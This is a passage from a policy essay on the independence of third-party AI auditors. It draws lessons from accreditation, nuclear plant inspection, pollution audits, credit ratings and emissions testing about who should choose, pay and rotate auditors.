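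The European Union's AI Act requires a notified body to approve certain high-risk AI systems before they can be sold. These systems include AI in medical devices that already need outside approval and some systems for biometric identification. Notified bodies are organizations that national authorities designate to assess products against EU law. Companies assess most other high-risk systems themselves. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, fall under separate rules that do not require a notified body's approval.

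In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act" in June 2026. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the draft would create a stricter system than any of the state laws. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their rules on conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the licenses of those that broke the law. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance and to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate, a judgment Illinois does not require of its auditors.

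The federal draft would also give the government more information. IVOs would have access to unredacted records and the developer's staff. The center would receive the results and could refer a case to the attorney general, and the public would get periodic reports combining the findings. The developer would still choose its auditor, but the auditor would have to worry about losing its license for being lenient, as well as about losing the client.

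Anthropic published its own proposal for federal law in the same month. It would let evaluators publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the developer behaved during the review. Evaluators would also judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, which Illinois doesn't require anyone to do. Anthropic suggested government money or a common fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

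In September, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged it to act before it adjourned. The Illinois act already allows developers to comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits at least about as strict as those in Illinois.

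## Whether the comparison between colleges and AI holds

The failure of ACICS is a warning about AI auditing only if similar causes affect AI auditing. The argument that they do has four premises.

1. The organizations that need approval created or control the body that grants it, or that body depends on them.
2. Approval brings something valuable.
3. The people who bear the harm of a bad product cannot judge its quality themselves.
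4. Whoever oversees the approving body is unable or unwilling to take away its authority.

The conclusion is that approvals drift towards leniency, because the approving body pleases its clients by saying yes and runs little risk that anyone will notice or punish its mistakes. This is a tendency across many decisions, so a few strict ones, such as ACICS's 2016 order to ITT, do not refute it.

### How far the premises hold for AI

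AI developers do not control the main AI auditors, but the auditors depend on the companies they examine. AIUC and Schellman rely on clients' fees, Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, and METR gets access to unreleased models only when a developer allows it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research on types of auditor and describes those selected by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection", meaning that they treat a client leniently to keep its business.

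The small number of frontier developers could make this dependence worse than it was in education. ACICS had about 250 member institutions in 2016, although ITT alone ran close to a fifth of the campuses it accredited. To roughly estimate concentration in AI, Stein and colleagues assumed six developers, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. An auditor that served only those six and charged in proportion to market share would get 25 percent of its income from each of the two largest. If all six paid the same, each would still supply about 17 percent, above the 10 or 15 percent often allowed in other industries.

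The premise that approval brings a valuable benefit is mostly not yet true for AI. No AI certificate is worth anything like the $3.3 billion a year that ACICS's approval brought its colleges, and a developer without a certificate can still sell its model. AI auditors therefore face less pressure today than ACICS did. But a single law could change that. The business schools' association was 40 years old when Congress made accreditation valuable in 1952, and the first version of California's SB 813 would have created a large legal benefit.

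Even a modest legal requirement can create demand for minimal audits. New York City requires bias audits of software that employers use in hiring. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that auditors there have an incentive to be only as independent as the law requires, whether or not that is enough. It warns of "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts people from the harm it should prevent, or even excuses it. The paper argues from incentives and does not count bad audits, but the law it discusses is already in force.

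People's ability to judge the quality of what puts them at risk depends on who they are. A company buying AI software usually knows more than an 18-year-old choosing a college. The company can test the product on its own data, ask for the auditor's full report, write compensation into the contract and switch suppliers the next year, while a student can do little of this. AI is therefore less of a credence good for business buyers than education is for students.

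People harmed by an AI model they don't use are worse off than the students were. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients never chose the model, saw its certificate or signed a contract with its developer, so being better informed would not protect them. Taxpayers were outside victims of the colleges too, since they bore much of the cost when the government canceled loans for Corinthian's students. But the students were the main victims, and they had at least some choice.

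The last premise is partly true. ANAB can already withdraw its accreditation from firms that certify companies to the ISO standard, and California will be able to remove auditors once its new rules take effect. Illinois has not given anyone that power, and no outside body supervises AIUC's scheme as a whole. Removing an AI auditor should be easier than removing ACICS was, because it would not force developers to close or cause students to lose their places.

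A shortage of auditors could cancel that advantage. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, found that the supply of capable AI auditors was lagging behind demand. If only two or three firms could audit a frontier developer, a regulator that needed an audit every year would hesitate to ban one of them. Faveri and colleagues also expect more organizations to start training and credentialing AI auditors, and fear that these organizations will lower their standards to compete on price and speed. AI auditors may then be able to shop for a credential as colleges could shop for an accreditor. To prevent this, the researchers propose that governments set minimum standards for training and credentials.

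### The nuclear industry's own inspector

Even if every premise were true of AI, the conclusion might not follow. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspector, and the inspections were strict. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists mainly of utility chief executives, and each utility contributes funding according to the number of reactors it owns. INPO grades plants instead of only approving them, but it otherwise fits the definition of a self-created accreditor.

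The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, examined INPO closely to see whether oil companies could copy it. INPO inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two more weeks on site, whereas ACICS teams usually stayed two or three days. A third of the INPO team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. Unlike ACICS, INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

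INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Between 10 and 15 percent of the grades were 3s or 4s, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner with a wider audience, INPO named only the plants with the top grade. This was much like ACICS's honor roll, except that INPO also made the executives of weak plants face their peers.

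INPO had to fight for this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a 2011 presentation published by CSIS, and the industry responded by giving INPO more power. The decisive case was Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO prevailed over an important member, but it needed more than three years and the regulator's help.

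Nuclear plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT research that modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO's contribution is still hard to separate from the NRC's, or from the effect of decades of practice at running the same reactors. INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot check them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether industry funding compromises its judgment. But the evidence supports the modest claim that an industry can run a demanding inspector, so control by members does not always produce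 leniency.

### A laboratory that fire insurers wanted

AIUC's founders cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a case where insurers paid for safety inspections, but some of the manufacturers whose products UL would test also helped fund it. Before the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, insurers considered refusing to cover buildings where miles of untried electrical wiring ran close to flammable plaster and jute. Local insurance associations brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. Merrill went on to found the testing laboratory with money from fire insurers and these manufacturers, according to UL's authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). The laboratory's 1901 charter allowed it to make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers, according to an encyclopedia article, *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*.

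By the 1980s UL wrote most of the standards it used, tested products against them, issued the label and charged the manufacturer. AIUC combines almost the same jobs, so combining them need not make a label worthless. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) gives several reasons why private standards can be stricter than people expect. A company that sells dangerous goods may face lawsuits, the engineers who write standards have professional norms, and an industry may accept strict rules to avoid stricter ones from the government. UL also has no members, so manufacturers cannot vote its leaders out. Many cities wrote UL's standards into their building codes, and large retailers wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, which made it hard for a manufacturer to do without the label.

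Even a trade association's staff can be stricter than its members. Cheit cites a study of home appliance makers whose association staff secured tougher standards than the companies would have supported on their own.

He then compared public and private standards in four fields, which a summary from Brown University lists as grain elevators, woodstoves, aviation fire safety and gas space heaters. The results partly confirmed the usual view that public standards are stricter, though private ones were sometimes surprisingly strict. Private bodies tended to act earlier and keep revising their standards, while agencies often acted once, after a disaster. Few private committees had genuine consumer representatives. He compared how strict the written standards were, so his results don't show how often UL's testers passed a faulty product.

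### What kept these bodies strict

The argument about leniency needs a fifth premise, which is that the people with power over the approving body lose little when it approves an applicant it should have refused. This was true of the college executives on ACICS's council, at least until 2016, but not of the utilities behind INPO or the fire insurers behind UL.

| | ACICS | INPO | UL | AI auditors in 2026 |
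|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses if a bad applicant passes | Students and taxpayers | Every utility | Fire insurers, as well as the public | Customers, outsiders and some insurers |
| Can a company go elsewhere? | Yes, to another accreditor | Hardly, since it would endanger its insurance | Yes, but many buyers and cities insist on UL's standards | Usually |
| What government can do to a failing company | Stop its student aid | Shut the plant | Refuse to approve the building | Very little before the Illinois audits begin in 2028 |

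Nuclear utilities share the consequences of one another's accidents. According to an NRC document, they supported INPO because they recognized that the action of any one utility affects them all. The title of the main book on INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position. The Price-Anderson Act strengthens this tie by requiring all reactor owners to contribute if an accident causes very large damages, so the plants in effect insure one another, as the blogger Devanney notes.

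ACICS's members also had a shared fate, since they all stood to lose when its recognition was in danger. But unlike utilities, which have no alternative to INPO, colleges could move to another accreditor, and many did.

AI developers share some risk as well. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to harsh laws for all of them. But a developer might also gain customers from a rival's failure, and it does not have to pay for a rival's accident. New companies enter the field often, and some are abroad, beyond the reach of American law. Newcomers are a problem even for INPO. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. Others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit.

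Private inspection of nuclear plants also has a strong regulator behind it. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and the NRC can shut the plant down. Offshore drilling shows what can happen when a regulator defers to industry. In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, asked the offshore drilling regulator to postpone a safety rule so that the institute could write its own standard, and the regulator agreed. The standard came out in 1993 and did not cover drilling rigs, according to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, a campaign group's article that quotes the oil spill commission.

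After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the presidential commission that investigated recommended that oil companies create a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It said the body must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, whose record of lobbying against safety rules made it unfit for the job. The same objection would apply to any AI trade association that both lobbied against safety laws and inspected its members. Also, no American regulator has power over AI developers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over nuclear plants, and the Illinois act provides only for fines.

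The third source of discipline is a payer who bears the losses. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It may look at INPO's grades, and it charges less for sites with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its coverage, and as of 2011 none had left. In AI, AIUC's partner insurers would pay for some failures, but they rely on AIUC's own tests.

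Copying the nuclear insurer would not fill this gap, because that insurer covers damage to the plant, cleanup and lost power, not harm to the neighbors. This coverage works well enough for a reactor because an accident that endangers the neighbors will usually wreck the plant too. But a model that helps someone attack a hospital does no damage to the developer's own computers, so such an insurer would pay nothing.

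Nuclear plant owners also have a stronger financial reason to care about safety than AI developers do. INPO's vice president told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so owners save money when advice prevents one. AI developers have a similar reason to fix errors that annoy customers, but much less reason to look for dangers that customers never see.

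### When public bodies do the auditing

If AI lacks most of what kept INPO and UL strict, governments could do some of the auditing themselves. Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in how nine audit systems divide the work. Eight are American, including those for aviation, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, and the ninth covers large online platforms in Europe. They split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

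Public bodies tended to do more of this work where the market was concentrated and where the audit was critical. An audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are expensive to verify, and the information is sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, whose risks are smaller and better understood, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

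On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, directly test AI models for critical risks when testing requires access to a model's internal workings or other sensitive information. Under public supervision, private firms could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. METR and the government institutes would then have separate roles set by law, instead of relying on separate invitations from developers.

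The paper describes which systems exist but does not measure which work best. Its nine cases and rough measures, such as using the length of ISO standards to gauge how uncertain the risks are, can suggest a pattern but not prove a cause. Higher education is not one of the nine cases, but the same reasoning would probably have favored private auditors under public supervision, because colleges are numerous and do limited harm to outsiders. The United States had that arrangement when ACICS approved Corinthian, but a sensible division of jobs is not enough if the supervisor does not act.

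Public auditing would also need many people. Stein and colleagues scaled the staffing of other regulators to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. They estimated 100 to 200 people based on the medical device regulator, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The range is too wide to plan a budget on, but even 100 people would be a substantial organization. The industry has also grown since 2024.

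### A standards board and the case against government

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board that would set the rules for AI audits and keep revising them. They prefer an independent board over direct regulation because AI changes too fast for fixed rules. They argue that a safety standard written for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023. They also think leaving the rules to the Frontier Model Forum could let developers keep control of them.

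Two of their suggestions would affect current practice. They want auditors' confidentiality agreements to be public, so readers of a report know what the auditor could not say. They also want auditors to report the failures they find, including those the company fixes before release. Under AIUC's current method, a company can fail the first round of attacks, repair its agent and receive a certificate. A buyer who knew about the first round would have a better idea of how carefully the company had built the agent.

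Other proposals would give such a body more power. Brundage and colleagues want it to be able to fine auditors and revoke their credentials, and suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests housing a board in a public agency or a separate public-interest institution. The board could require companies to change auditors regularly and bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

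Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and structure to a coalition that includes AI companies, auditors and governments. They admit that a board alone would not prevent capture. If the companies supplied most of the money and members, the board could become another self-created body, one level above the auditors.

Another objection to a board under government control is that governments lack expertise. The oil spill commission thought regulators were unlikely ever to know as much as the companies that drill, partly because companies pay better. INPO, which had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, avoids this problem by matching the industry's salaries. AI companies pay their researchers so much that a public auditor would probably struggle even more to compete.

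The other objection is that governments can be captured too. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the offshore drilling agency both enforced safety and collected the government's revenue from oil wells, which gave it a reason to want more drilling. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. But the NRC also shut Peach Bottom around that time, so an agency can be too deferential in general and still act when a case is bad enough.

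These failures are a reason not to rely on a public body alone, but they do not justify relying only on private auditors. A public body can borrow experts, as INPO does from the utilities, and Congress could bar it from having any financial stake in the growth of AI. A private auditor cannot give itself the legal power to demand documents or stop a product. The commission reached a similar view about oil, recommending an industry inspector to supplement government regulation, not replace it.

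The NRC now plans fewer inspections of power plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk reforms, roles at Day 1 of RIC 2026* (2026) reports that the wider overhaul of the agency has led some people to question its independence, and that Nieh defends it as independent. INPO's inspections may be good enough to justify the cut. But INPO prevailed at Peach Bottom partly because the NRC could close the plant, and if the NRC inspects less, it will take longer to notice if INPO becomes lenient.

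## Evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor

An AI company can usually replace its auditor, unlike a nuclear utility, which cannot easily replace INPO. A simple model helps show when the risk of being replaced would tempt an auditor to be lenient.

Suppose an auditor finds that a client deserves to fail. If the auditor passes the client anyway, there is a chance *p* that someone discovers the false pass, and the auditor then loses *L* through lawsuits, penalties and departing clients. If the auditor reports the failure, there is a chance *q* that the client leaves, and the auditor then loses that client's future fees, *V*. The auditor gains from reporting the failure only if *p* × *L* exceeds *q* × *V*.

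In this example, which uses invented numbers, two auditors each expect $30 million in future fees. One has 60 equal clients and the other has three.

| | 60 clients | Three clients |
|---|---|---|
| Future fees from one client (*V*) | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Chance that a strict finding loses the client (*q*) | 30% | 30% |
| Expected cost of strictness (*q* × *V*) | $150,000 | $3 million |
| Loss if someone discovers a false pass (*L*) | $10 million | $10 million |
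| Chance of discovery (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost of leniency (*p* × *L*) | $1 million | $1 million |

The auditor with 60 clients does better to report the failure, while the one with three clients does better to hide it until the chance of discovery rises above 30 percent. Frontier AI auditing looks more like the three-client case because there are so few developers.

The model leaves out professional pride and honest mistakes, so it can't predict what a particular auditor will do. But it makes the remedies easier to compare. If the client no longer chooses its auditor, *q* falls. Limiting how much an auditor can earn from one client reduces *V*. Inspecting auditors raises *p*, and heavier penalties raise *L*.

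### An experiment with polluting factories

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The court added safeguards that seem strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

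The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800. Many auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

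- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit. These second inspections are called backchecks.
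- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the backchecks found that 59 percent were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings.

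Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5 percent under the new rules. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed what the same firms reported, beyond any effect it had in attracting honest firms.

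About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, a reduction that large would exceed the legal limit itself, which indicates how far above the limit some plants were. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

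Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 50 percent over a limit, but in over 70 percent when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

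Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could simply keep the extra money, and backchecks would do less good if auditors could still attract clients by being known as lenient.

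Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. No similar jump occurred at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped on top of the other changes, but it is weaker evidence than the random draw because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks had their own effect, since auditors who had recently had one at a plant under the old rules began to report more accurately at plants under those rules.

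Some psychologists argue that people cannot stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client, which would mean that better incentives do little to help. In the Gujarat experiment, better incentives greatly reduced false reporting. But much of that false reporting was probably deliberate, since an auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample knows it is made up. An AI auditor who gives a developer the benefit of the doubt on a hard question may be sincere, and a bonus might not change the judgment.

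A pollution reading is also easy to repeat, because two people can sample the same pipe ten days apart with the same equipment. Some AI tests allow an even closer comparison if the developer preserves the exact model version. But no instrument can measure whether managers took a safety warning seriously, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to apply to that part of an audit. Such a bonus could even lead auditors to focus on the parts that someone can score.

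### When auditors compete for clients

Competition usually makes sellers try harder to please their customers, which is a problem when the customer wants a pass. Credit ratings are a good place to look for this effect because the government attaches benefits to them, as it does to college accreditation. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds depend on the ratings of the bonds they hold.

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under more and less competition.

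Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and tracked bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one version of the analysis, when competition was low, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. The ratio was only 2.2 when competition was high.

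Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had expanded in industries where defaults were harder to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to how profitable an industry was or how much it borrowed. The usual explanation, that companies shop for a good rating, doesn't fit well either, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

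The authors' preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to preserve future profits. More competition lowers those profits, which reduces *L* in the model. An agency may therefore become more lenient even if no client has threatened to leave.

The result does not hold for every market. The same paper cites research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. It also cites a study in which insurance companies' ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market. Becker and Milbourn studied only corporate bonds, so their findings do not explain the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

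Vehicle emissions tests provide a much larger sample. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price of a test, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed, that amounts to about one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The estimate was slightly higher after controlling for each car's model, age and mileage.

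Several comparisons suggest that leniency is the cause. Nearby competitors made no such difference to facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's or a utility's, and could not lose customers. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, which gives a rough idea of *q* in this market.

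The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test, but some of the car's internal checks then show up as incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for later cars. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A test that is harder to manipulate can therefore keep auditors honest even if clients still choose them.

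Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates. The fixed price may also have led firms to compete on leniency more than they would elsewhere. But together the two studies are a reason to doubt that having more auditors would improve AI audits if developers still chose among them. One advantage of the current shortage of auditors is that a developer with a strict auditor has few others to try.

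### When someone else pays

Credit ratings also offer a natural test of whether it matters who pays, because the agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, as Jiang and colleagues explain in a summary of their work. In the four years between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The increase appeared only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This pattern makes it harder to argue that the ratings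 rose because S&P had changed its general view of the economy. But the study covers only one switch by one agency, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

Duflo and colleagues cite a later study that compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger *V*.

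Clothing, toy and electronics brands often send auditors to check their suppliers for child labor, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does, which allows a test outside finance of whether it matters who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one of the world's largest inspection companies' records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

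Audits reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5). The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the gap. But brands usually chose the payer, and the choice was not random. The researchers believed, based on interviews, that it was unrelated to a factory's record. The data also include only the violations that auditors reported, and no second inspection showed how many they missed.

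An 8 percent difference is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit, even when the supplier paid, whereas the Gujarat plants both chose and paid their auditors. If that is the reason, taking the choice of auditor away from the developer may matter more than having someone else pay. But the two studies measured different things in different industries, so comparing them cannot settle the point.

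Payment by users also has a drawback, because those who don't pay can still use the results. Rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers around the time that cheap photocopying began to let investors read ratings others had bought. Likewise, if one bank paid for a thorough audit of an AI model, its competitors could use the published result for free, so each bank would prefer to let another pay.

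Users may also want a particular answer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings tend to favor clients who already have a position in the rated company. The bias was weaker when the company's investors were more sophisticated. Similarly, a bank that had built its customer service around one AI model might not want a report that forced it to rebuild that service.

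The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, goes further and argues that having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the agencies could tell better securities from worse ones, but not that they set ratings at the right level, which is what matters when a regulator or buyer relies on a fixed passing grade.

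For AI, the most suitable outside payers are probably insurers and governments. An insurer that covers many customers of the same model can justify paying for an audit that no single customer would buy. A government can pay on behalf of people who never use the model but could suffer from its misuse. Neither needs many auditors, but they do need staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one, and these staff would come from the same small group of experts.

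### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Brands that send auditors to their suppliers are arguably an exception, but assignment by a neutral third party is rare. The new AI laws do not provide for it. California bans assessor fees that depend on the result, but developers can still choose their assessors.

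Assigning auditors would be simple with only a handful of developers. Suppose six developers need a yearly audit and three firms can do the work. An agency could draw names to give each firm two developers. If it drew again every year, each firm would often have to learn a new company's systems from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when an auditor must do a lot of work to understand the client, as with a large company's accounts, and auditing a frontier AI developer clearly requires that kind of work.

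A developer could also guess its next auditor fairly well if it had a financial tie to one of the three firms, because the random draw would then be between only two. The developer could also buy voluntary evaluations from all three firms. A firm that wrote a harsh report in an assigned audit might then lose its voluntary evaluation work, so *q* would fall but not reach zero.

Money is a smaller obstacle. At Brundage and colleagues' minimum of $1 million each, six audits with deep internal access would cost about $6 million a year. The Gujarat pool paid nearly twice the usual price, which here would bring the total to about $11 million. Each developer's share would then be less than 0.4 percent of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which the Illinois audit requirement begins. A generous fee would also help auditors recruit skilled people who could earn more at the developers.

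Deciding who should run the pool is harder. In Gujarat, academic researchers raised the money and assigned auditors to plants, and they had no interest in seeing any plant pass. The experiment lasted two years, so it could not show whether a permanent agency would stay as neutral, or whether auditors and backcheckers would eventually collude. A pool run by the developers' trade association would be less neutral.

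Neither assignment nor pooling would give the auditor control over publication. *Outsider Oversight* cites the audit that HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. The paper describes the public reporting of that audit as conflicted, and argues that a company can distort even a consultant's careful work if it controls how the results are published.

### Rotating auditors

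Rotation forces a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. The auditor then has fewer future fees to lose by being strict, and a new auditor may notice what the previous one had stopped seeing.

Evidence from credit ratings supports the idea that long relationships make auditors lenient. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer received better ratings but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to mislead or pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

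In the factory audits, teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when at least one member had inspected the factory before. Short and colleagues controlled for the number of audits a factory had already had, so improvement over time does not fully explain the finding. They recommend that brands ask for individual inspectors to be rotated regularly. Several managers at inspection companies told them that sending the same people back made an audit quicker and cheaper.

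Rotation alone did not prevent false readings in Gujarat. A three-year limit on how long an auditor could serve the same plant was already in force when 29 percent of readings were false. Plants still chose their next auditor, so a firm that had to give up one plant needed a reputation that would appeal to other plants.

Rotation also wastes expertise. The same study of factories found that inspectors with more years at their auditing company reported more violations, though the gain shrank with time, and that training helped as well. Inspectors can use this general experience at the next factory, but not their knowledge of a particular client, which matters much more for an AI developer than for a garment factory. A short limit could remove the auditor just as it began to understand where a company might hide something. In the debate over the 2002 accounting reforms, three former chairmen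 of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favor of compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

With so few qualified AI auditors, a long limit on an auditor's tenure with a developer is more realistic than a short one. California requires companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change their verifier every six years. If Illinois applied the same limit to its AI audits, which begin in 2028, developers would first have to change auditors in 2034, when there might be more firms to choose from. In the meantime, an audit firm could replace some members of each team every year, which would require more trained people but no additional firms. If only two firms could do the work, they would keep inheriting each other's clients. Each could expose the other's mistakes, but would also have a reason to keep quiet, because the other would later review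 its work.

### Later jobs and other services

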